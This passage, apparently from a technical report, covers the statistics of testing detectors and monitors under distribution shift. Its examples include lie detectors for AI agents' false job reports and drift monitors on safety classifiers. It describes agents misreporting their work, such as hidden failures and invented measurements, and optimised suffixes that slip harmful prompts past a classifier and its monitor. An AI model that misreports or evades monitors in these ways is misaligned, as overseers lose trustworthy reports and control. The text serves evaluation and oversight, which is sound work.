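Synthetic data can sometimes give a more accurate estimate than real data alone. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, address the problem of a real test set with too few people from a small group. Their example is a population dataset with few older Black people. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is a and the test contains n people from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

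√(a × (1 − a) / n)

If a test set includes only 20 people from a small group and a classifier is 80% accurate on them, the standard error of that accuracy is about 9 percentage points. A method called 3S Testing trains a generative model on the real test set and uses it to generate many more cases from the group. The classifier's accuracy on those cases is the new estimate.

The generated cases can help, even though they contain no new information about the world, because the generative model learns relationships from the whole dataset and applies them to the small group. This replaces some random error with the generative model's errors. Suppose those errors bias the estimate by 4 points and add a random error of 3 points. The typical total error is then √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, compared with 9 for the real cases alone. The bias could be much larger if the small group follows different relationships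 that are not apparent from its few real members.

3S Testing can also simulate a shift. To estimate accuracy in an older population, for example, the researchers draw ages from the new distribution and generate the other characteristics to match:

new distribution = P(other characteristics | age) × new P(age)

They can repeat this for progressively larger shifts to see when performance starts to fall. They need no data from the new population, but the relationship between age and everything else must stay the same, so the method does not cover concept shift.

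van Breugel and colleagues report that 3S Testing estimated performance more accurately than real test data alone, both for small groups and under plausible shifts. Combining synthetic and real data helped almost consistently. To measure uncertainty, they trained several generative models and compared the resulting estimates. All of those models learn from the same real data, however, so they may agree with each other and still be wrong about cases that the data lacks.

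3S Testing suits a fraud detector, whose inputs are mostly tables of amounts, times and locations. It is harder to apply to text, because someone first has to label properties such as language or task. A lie detector faces a bigger obstacle, because 3S Testing starts from real labelled cases. A company with no confirmed lies has no real examples on which to train a generative model.

Synthetic data is still useful for controlled experiments. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe two advantages of using it as a "probe" in this way. Researchers can change the weather or lighting in a scene while keeping everything else fixed, so they can attribute a drop in performance to that change. They can also simulate dangerous or unusual situations that real test sets rarely contain. The conclusions depend on how faithfully the simulation represents reality, and researchers have explored this use much less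 than synthetic training data.

### What official texts and researchers propose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that no standards existed for the quality of these evaluations. They proposed four criteria, including external validity, which means that results hold outside the test.

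The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes external validity in its definition of a rigorous evaluation, meaning that results must be suitable as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. The code also mentions measures similar to the steps above, such as controlling for spurious correlations, keeping test data out of training, and varying individual parts of an evaluation.

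These definitions don't specify a minimum number of environments, a limit on how far a test may differ from use, or a required performance. They also concern evaluations of an AI model, not of a detector that monitors it. If a developer used a lie detector in such an evaluation, the detector's errors would affect the result, but the definitions include no procedure for measuring them.

The AI Act's requirements are binding, but the code is not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance in other appropriate ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026.

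NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. Benchmarking a language model is a different task from testing a separate classifier on real traffic. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations, explicitly excludes how to build an evaluation, interpret its results and test safeguards by attacking them. Developers of misuse classifiers therefore need other guidance for those tasks.

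The principles in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* apply directly to detectors but are not binding. On whether researchers must document how a method transfers between distributions, there were 12 votes for "must-have" and 3 for "nice-to-have". One group proposed that researchers name the intended deployment distribution, state what they know about transfer to it, and study at least two distributions if the method involves training. Because the group considered an assessment of the relevant kind of generalisation desirable but not essential, a study of two similar sets of staged lies could meet its minimum requirements.

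Participants disagreed more about whether researchers must state their intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven voted for "must-have", five for "nice-to-have" and two for neither. One participant suggested requiring it for deployed methods but not for research papers. Participants also agreed that safety claims about a deployed model need stronger evidence than a paper exploring a new technique does, but they set no standard for either.

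*SIFT* gives the most specific advice, in a checklist for developers about to deploy a detector. Mohammad and colleagues recommend 50–100 human labels from the intended setting, a check of how often the annotators agree, and training data from at least three environments with more than 100 examples each. They also say the detector should withhold a verdict on at most about 10% of cases. SIFT itself does so on 51%, so they recommend averaging several simpler detectors instead.

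The checklist does not specify how to choose which cases to label, or how much agreement with human judgments is enough. If one report in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing a false one. Such a sample can reveal frequent false alarms but can't measure recall.

The accompanying advice on thresholds is also partly backwards. It defines a high score as "faithful", then recommends a lower threshold for medical uses to catch more unfaithful reasoning. Lowering the threshold would instead classify more reasoning as faithful and catch less unfaithful reasoning. A developer following the checklist should first try both thresholds on labelled cases.

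## How should uncertainty about a detector be reported?

A recall figure from a test can be wrong for three reasons. The test may have too few cases, so luck has a large effect on the result. It may have too few kinds of case, so one unusual scenario can move the average. Real cases may also differ from everything in the test by an unknown amount. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the number of cases, so a developer who reports only that interval makes the result look more certain than it is.

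### Too few cases

Suppose a detector catches all 50 lies in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the lies are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 5.8%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore 5.8%, or about one lie in 17. For k misses in n cases, the exact binomial bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a 5% chance. When k is zero, the bound is close to 3/n.

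Many evaluations use a simpler formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed):

estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting error bars for language model evaluations. He treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the error bars show the uncertainty about performance on that population. If the sample consists of staged lies, the error bars apply only to performance on staged lies.

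For 50 catches out of 50, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 cases to see how often such intervals contain the true value. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They have no objection to the formula for tests with thousands of cases, but for small ones they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. These are the two-sided 95% intervals for no misses in 50:

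| Method | Interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact binomial | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, all miss rates equally likely beforehand | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The upper limits exceed 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary in general, but the extra width is tolerable in a safety claim. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases, does not help when the detector catches all 50 cases, because every resample also has no misses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases.

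A very low false positive rate, such as the 0.05% in the earlier base-rate example, takes many more cases to establish. The table gives the approximate number of independent harmless cases a developer needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a target:

| Target | With no false alarms | With one | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
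| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 21,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

Developers should plan for a few false alarms. If a detector's true rate of false alarms is 0.02%, below the 0.05% target, a test with 6,000 cases has only a 30% chance of producing none.

These calculations also assume the labels are correct. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw scores from a language model judge produce too many false findings. On many measures of agreement between the judge and humans, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A developer whose labels come from a language model therefore cannot justify the interval by citing high agreement with humans.

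A developer can compare two detectors by running both on the same cases and analysing the difference on each case, as Miller recommends for language models. If each detector's recall has a standard error of 3 points, the difference in recall has a standard error of 4.2 points when the detectors are tested on separate cases, and 3 points when they are tested on the same cases and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

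### Related cases

Synthetic test sets often contain many versions of one scenario. Suppose the 50 lies are ten rewordings of each of five scenarios, and the detector catches either all ten rewordings of a scenario or none. The test then has only five independent results, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 5.8% to 45%.

Related cases usually agree less than that. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m cases in each group, the variance of the average increases by a factor called the design effect:

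design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. For example, the company with the hypothetical lie detector found that its probe flagged 600 of 20,000 recent jobs, or 3%. If the jobs were independent, the 95% interval would be 2.8% to 3.2%. If they came from 2,000 customers with ten jobs each and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8 and the interval would be 2.6% to 3.4%.

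Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the test results. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template, to show how much the number of groups matters. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time from varying numbers of templates and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score:

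| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of score | Ordinary interval contains true score | Interval from resampling templates contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true value about half the time. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Adding more problems from the same templates would not help much. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

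Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot test or earlier systems' results, and widening the interval accordingly. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74, so the interval for ten templates had to be 2.8 times as wide. After this correction, the intervals for the concentrated tests contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

A detector developer could also do this with an earlier detector's results on the same scenarios, but ρ varies too much for everyone to use one standard value. It was only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified.

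### Too few kinds of case

In this invented example, the company runs its final test of the probe on five scenario families that it has not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Each family contains 200 independent false reports. Recall is 99%, 95%, 90% and 60% in the four families that include an instruction to lie, and 31% in the one that does not. The average is 75%.

The company could pool all 1,000 reports. The half-width of the 95% interval is then:

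1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.027, or about 3 points

Alternatively, it could treat the five families as the sample. Their recalls have a standard deviation of 29 points, so the half-width is:

2.776 × 29 / √5 = 36 points

The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from 39% to 111%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the company should report 39% to 100%.

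Collecting 10,000 reports from each family would narrow the pooled interval to ±0.4 points but leave the interval based on the spread between families at about ±36. Testing 20 families with the same spread would narrow that second interval to about ±14, so the company would gain much more from writing new scenarios than from adding reports to existing ones.

Even the wide interval applies only to average recall across many families. For recall in one new family, the same method gives an interval of ±88 points, which covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

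The calculation assumes that the five families are like a random sample of those the probe will be used on. But developers usually choose scenarios because they are easy to stage or because someone has thought of them. The average also weights each family equally. If four-fifths of real false reports resembled the family without an instruction and the rest were spread evenly over the others, recall would be 42%, not 75%.

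In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, it distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the test questions are only a sample of that population. On one science benchmark, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

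The company has a similar choice between describing the five families it tested and describing the wider population of families. For average recall on these five alone, the correct half-width is about 2 points, because the families are fixed and only the reports within them vary. The pooled figure of 3 points is slightly too wide for that purpose and far too narrow for predicting recall on other families.

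AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These models estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each system. NIST says that they often give narrower intervals than simple averages, at the cost of more assumptions about the data. A version for detectors could be:

log-odds of catching a lie = overall level + effect of its family

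Family effects would follow a normal distribution whose spread the developer estimates from the results. Working in log-odds keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. For the company's five families, a rough calculation gives a central value of 87% and an interval of 32% to 99%. The central value is higher than 75% because it describes a typical family, not the average across families. With only five families, the company could not check whether the normal distribution fits.

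### Why the detector's own confidence does not measure the shift

Many detectors output a probability, but it can move away from 50% on unfamiliar cases, as it does in the earlier example with a real signal and an artefact. If the detector turns its score into a probability using the synthetic data, it is perfectly calibrated on the synthetic test. But a typical harmful case in use has the signal without the artefact, and the detector gives it a 0.25% probability of being harmful. The detector is confidently wrong because its training data contains no cases where the two features conflict.

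In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early, large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The methods they compared included temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant chosen on validation data, and ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models (ten in this study).

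| Method | Median gap, CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile, CIFAR-10 | Median gap, ImageNet | Upper quartile, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably as distortions became stronger. The gap grew less with ensembles. On advertising-click data, temperature scaling gave a slightly larger median gap than no correction.

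The problem was worse when the inputs belonged to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time.

Later results are somewhat more encouraging. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers were better calibrated than older ones and lost less calibration under shift. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. On new kinds of question, the predictions were partly useful but poorly calibrated. Developers still cannot assume that a detector's probabilities will stay accurate on real cases, so they need labelled cases from the new setting to check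 them.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guaranteed error rate for any classifier, however badly calibrated its scores are. Suppose the company has 99 false reports that it did not use for training. It ranks them by score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest. A new false report is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is 10 in 100. With the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores, the guarantee is:

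probability of a miss ≤ k / (n + 1)

Other versions output a set of possible labels instead of a flag. If the set for a report contains both "honest" and "false", the company can send the report to a human reviewer.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from the company's own sample could have a higher miss rate. With 50 false reports and the threshold set at the lowest score, the average miss rate is at most 1/51, or about 2%. But one in 20 such samples would give a threshold with a miss rate above 5.8%, which is also the exact upper bound for a detector that misses none of 50 false reports.

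The method requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from a single distribution satisfy this condition, but staged and real lies generally do not. If real lies score 2 points lower than staged ones, recall could fall from 95% to 37%, as in the earlier threshold example, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift. Their version gives each calibration case a weight:

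weight of x = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in the calibration data

For example, if long transcripts make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of real use, each long transcript gets a weight of 5 and each short one a weight of about 0.56. Because these weights are unequal, 1,000 calibration cases give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

To use this version, a developer needs to know the weights or estimate them well. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from real ones, which requires no labels. But if that classifier is almost always right, the two sets hardly overlap, and weighting cannot make up for the kinds of case missing from the calibration set. Weighting also does not correct for concept shift, such as when a shortcut predicts the label only in staged data.

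Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 how far the guarantee can weaken when the cases are not exchangeable. Their limit depends on the distance between the distributions, which the developer does not know. Other versions adjust the threshold during use, but they need the correct labels as they go.

A developer who cannot estimate the shift can still calculate how much it might matter. Suppose up to 40% of real lies are unlike anything in the test. If recall on the other 60% is 75%, overall recall is between 45% (if the detector misses every unfamiliar lie) and 85% (if it catches them all). The 40% is a judgement, so this range is not a confidence interval, but readers can substitute their own figure.

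### How often evaluations report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately across the review's questions. The review covered benchmark papers, so the rate for studies of detectors may be higher or lower.

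An interval alone would not have made all of these results reliable, because the usual formulas for intervals assume a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get.

Arawjo still cited the 16% figure in September 2026, but noted that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now call for evaluators to quantify uncertainty. Arawjo complains that such guidelines often don't specify methods, particularly for small tests and for scores from language model judges.

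### An example of a results statement

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for evaluating language models that screen scientific literature, advises researchers to publish the complete table of correct and incorrect classifications so that others can calculate different measures. For results from a sample, it also recommends reporting an interval for every measure and explaining how the interval was calculated. Researchers should also explain how they counted cases in which the model gave no valid answer.

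The company could follow this advice by publishing the counts for each family, along with exact 95% intervals for recall:

| Scenario family | False reports caught | False reports missed | Recall | Honest reports flagged | Honest reports not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed build | 198 | 2 | 99% (96–100%) | 2 | 198 |
| Missing file | 190 | 10 | 95% (91–98%) | 1 | 199 |
| Skipped review | 180 | 20 | 90% (85–94%) | 3 | 197 |
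| Invented measurement | 120 | 80 | 60% (53–67%) | 5 | 195 |
| Hidden failure, no instruction to lie | 62 | 138 | 31% (25–38%) | 9 | 191 |

Its statement could then read:

> The company tested the probe on 2,000 staged reports from five scenario families that it had not used for training, with a threshold fixed before the test. The probe gave a valid score for every report. Average recall across the families was 75%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 100% if the families resemble a random draw from those that occur in use. Recall was lowest (31%) in the family without an instruction to lie, which is the most similar to real use. The probe flagged 3.0% of 20,000 recent jobs, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 3.4% after allowing for repeated jobs from the same customers. If one report in 1,000 is false and recall is 75%, about 2.5% of flags will be correct. The ends of the two intervals give a range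 of about 1% to 4%. The company has no confirmed false reports from real use, so the intervals leave out any difference between staged and real false reports. They also leave out errors in the labels and changes in later versions of the agent. Recall in use could be below 39%, so users should not treat an unflagged report as verified.

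## Can performance in use be estimated when few real cases are labelled?

The company in the earlier example has no confirmed false reports from real use, but it has thousands of unlabelled jobs. These can show that real use differs from the test. To estimate the detector's errors from that difference, the company needs either some labels or assumptions about what changed.

### An upper limit on error in use

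Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is:

error in use ≤ test error + ½ × distance + λ

Error is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Any two rules that the training method could produce may disagree at different rates on test inputs and real ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between those rates, over all pairs of rules. It requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the rules agree. Finding the largest difference exactly is usually too hard, so researchers approximate it by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones.

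The last term, λ, is the test error plus the error in use for the single rule that does best across both settings. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. If the old and new users agree on what counts as spam, one rule can work for both and λ is small.

The limit follows from combining three inequalities. The detector's error in use is at most the best joint rule's error in use plus the rate at which the two disagree on real inputs. That rate differs from their rate of disagreement on test inputs by at most half the distance. The two can disagree on a test input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors.

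λ cannot be measured from unlabelled inputs alone because it includes an error rate in use. For example, unlabelled logs may show that odd tool output is common in use, but not whether it accompanies false reports or honest ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires some labels from the new setting. A developer can assume that λ is small, but a shortcut that predicts the label only in staged data can make it large.

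The limit can also be too loose to use. In the earlier two-feature example, the artefact is above 0 in 50% of test inputs but only 2.3% of real ones, so half the distance is at least 47.7 points. If half of the real inputs are harmful, the results are:

| Detector | Test error | Upper limit on error in use | Actual error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and artefact | 1.3% | At least 49%, plus λ | 46% |
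| Real signal only | 15.9% | At least 64%, plus λ | 15.9% |

The limit is higher for the better detector, because the distance is the same for both and only the test error differs.

The limit also covers only overall error, which, like accuracy, is a poor guide when positives are rare. If one input in 2,000 is harmful, a detector proven to have an error below 1% in use could still miss every harmful input.

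### Predicting accuracy from a line

Actual losses are often more regular than the theory requires. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the results fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage to a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Accuracy usually fell, but by a predictable amount:

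probit(accuracy on shifted data) = slope × probit(accuracy on familiar data) + constant

Finding the slope and constant normally takes labelled data from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate them without it. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement followed a line with nearly the same slope and constant. A developer can therefore train several classifiers, fit the line to their agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. R² measures how well a line fits, and 1 is a perfect fit:

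| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new collection | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The method's average error was at most 2 percentage points where agreement followed a line, but individual predictions can be further off. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original photographs, the two fitted lines give 88% and 89% on CIFAR-10.1, but 84% and 88% on CIFAR-10.2.

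The tissue samples are the closest to a detection task, since the classifier has to flag images that contain a tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. Accuracy also did not follow a clear line for some artificial distortions, such as random noise. In the hospital example, agreement between models also fits a line poorly, which can serve as a warning because it is visible without labels. But the slopes for agreement and accuracy match only in neural networks, not in simpler models such as random forests.

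The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments in which the colour of a handwritten digit partly predicted its label. Models that scored higher on familiar data also did better on shifted data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. Data for lie detectors can have both wrong labels and shortcuts like colour, since GPT-5 changed a quarter of the labels collected by Hopkins and colleagues and many staged lies contain shortcuts. The detector a developer picks for its high test score could then be one of the worst in use.

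High agreement is not evidence of accuracy when classifiers share a shortcut. If half of real inputs are harmful, the two rules that scored equally in the earlier example, with artefact weights of 2 and 14, agree on at least 84% of real inputs, but their accuracies are 61% and 51%. Agreement may still be useful for ranking. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of label-free methods, reports rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between predicted and actual performance on two image datasets, even though the models' confidence was badly calibrated on both.

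### Why every label-free method needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even a developer with perfect knowledge of the test distribution and all real inputs would still need an assumption that determines how labels relate to inputs in use.

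A small invented example shows why. A detector reads a single yes/no property of each report and flags the reports that have it. In a balanced test it flags 80% of false reports and 10% of honest ones, or 45% of all reports. In real use it flags 17%. One explanation is label shift, which means that false reports are rarer but each class looks the same as before. Another is covariate shift, which means that the property is rarer but indicates a false report as reliably as before. Both fit the unlabelled data perfectly:

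| Assumption | Share of reports that are false | Recall | Precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 10% | 80% | 47% | 11% |
| Covariate shift | 30% | 50% | 89% | 17% |

Labelling a few reports would show whether label shift or covariate shift is the right assumption, but collecting more unlabelled reports never would. Among 50 flagged reports, a reviewer should find about 24 false ones under label shift and 44 under covariate shift. If the count fits neither, both assumptions are wrong.

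Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of test cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of test cases exceed, then finds the share of real inputs that exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Across many image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

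This method fails when a classifier is confidently wrong. For the shortcut detector in the two-feature example, it would estimate 96% accuracy in use, but the true accuracy is 54%.

### Monitors that detect a change in the data

Developers can also watch for change after deployment. A drift monitor compares recent inputs or scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers of harmful prompts, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

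D = largest gap, over all values s, between the share of recent scores up to s and the share of reference scores up to s

In each of 800 runs, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different set, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor succeeded if it raised an alarm after the switch and stayed quiet on a separate harmless stream. It succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch. In the other 106 runs, it also raised an alarm, but either before the switch or on the harmless stream as well.

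Leong cautions that these results measure whether monitors detect a constructed change in scores, not whether they detect lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. A more worrying case is a classifier that loses accuracy without a visible change in its scores. In a small test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier rate them as safe. That classifier's scores looked ordinary, and its monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

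The switch was also abrupt. In a simulation that mixed harmful prompts into harmless traffic, harmful prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect the change in 80% of runs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Attacks that make up one prompt in 2,000, or 0.05%, are far below both levels.

Ordinary variation in harmless prompts can also set off a monitor. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, such as code and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%, so a developer should use representative traffic to set the alarm threshold.

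A detector may perform no worse on inputs that a monitor correctly flags as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that a monitor classed most images in one dataset as outliers, although the classifiers were still highly accurate on them. On another dataset, the model with the most outliers was the most accurate.

A monitor can instead check each input separately and send unfamiliar ones to a person. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each recording's internal representation lies from the genuine speech and from the fakes in the detector's training data. If a recording is close to only one of the two groups, the system accepts the detector's verdict. If it is close to both or far from both, the monitor raises an alert.

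The monitor was tested on four detectors and three datasets. In a collection of real-world recordings, it reduced the share of fakes that the worst detector accepted as genuine without an alert from 61.7% to 0.02%. It sent 79.5% of all recordings in that collection to review, but it did identify risky cases, because sending the same share at random would still have let through about 12.7% of the fakes.

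The monitor can create a lot of review work. Alert rates ranged from 17.9% to 99.7%, and reached 81.1% even on the benchmark that had supplied a detector's training data. Genuine recordings triggered some of these alerts, probably because of different codecs and recording conditions. Prokeš and colleagues stress that the monitor does not make the detector more accurate. Its benefit in use depends on how well people judge the recordings they receive, but the tests used only existing datasets and no human reviewers.

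### Correcting machine labels with human ones

To monitor errors directly, a developer needs some correct labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of human labels with many from a machine. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated error = error by machine labels on unlabelled inputs + (error by human labels − error by machine labels, both on the human-labelled inputs)

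Suppose a language model labels 15,000 inputs, and by its labels the detector is wrong on 2% of them. People and the model both label another 1,000 inputs, on which the detector is wrong 4% of the time by the human labels and 2.5% by the model's. The model's labels understate the error by 1.5 points, so adding this to the original 2% gives an estimate of 3.5%. This correction removes the average bias in the model's labels, however poor they are. Poor labels only make the estimate noisier, and the method gives them less weight when past data shows that they are unhelpful.

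The monitor calculates a lower confidence limit for the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit for the error before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The developer chooses the tolerance and the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm. That maximum holds regardless of the kind of shift or the quality of the machine labels. But the human labels must be correct and come from a random sample of current inputs, so labelling only the inputs that users complain about would not be enough.

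Zhang and colleagues used one human label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, with a permitted false alarm probability of 25% unless stated otherwise:

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with combined labels | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions to a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

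Machine labels saved 30 to 40 human labels, a modest gain. On the image task, a method that used no human labels did not raise an alarm during the experiment. A better labelling model brought the alarm sooner on the question task, where it came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model tried.

Because the monitor averages error since deployment, a long good period delays later alarms. If error is 2% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 600 steps to pass 5%, even without allowing for uncertainty. The monitor also tracks only overall error, so a developer who cares about recall on rare attacks has to look for missed cases directly.

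### How many unflagged inputs to review

As with the misuse classifiers, finding misses means reading inputs that the detector did not flag. If it flags only a small share of inputs, a random sample of the rest should contain about this many misses:

expected misses = inputs reviewed × prevalence × (1 − recall)

With a prevalence of 1 in 2,000 and a recall of 80%, reviewing 10,000 unflagged inputs should turn up 10,000 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 1 miss. At one minute each, that is 167 hours of work. The result says little about recall:

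| True recall | Expected misses in 10,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 40% | 3 | 5% |
| 0% | 5 | 0.7% |

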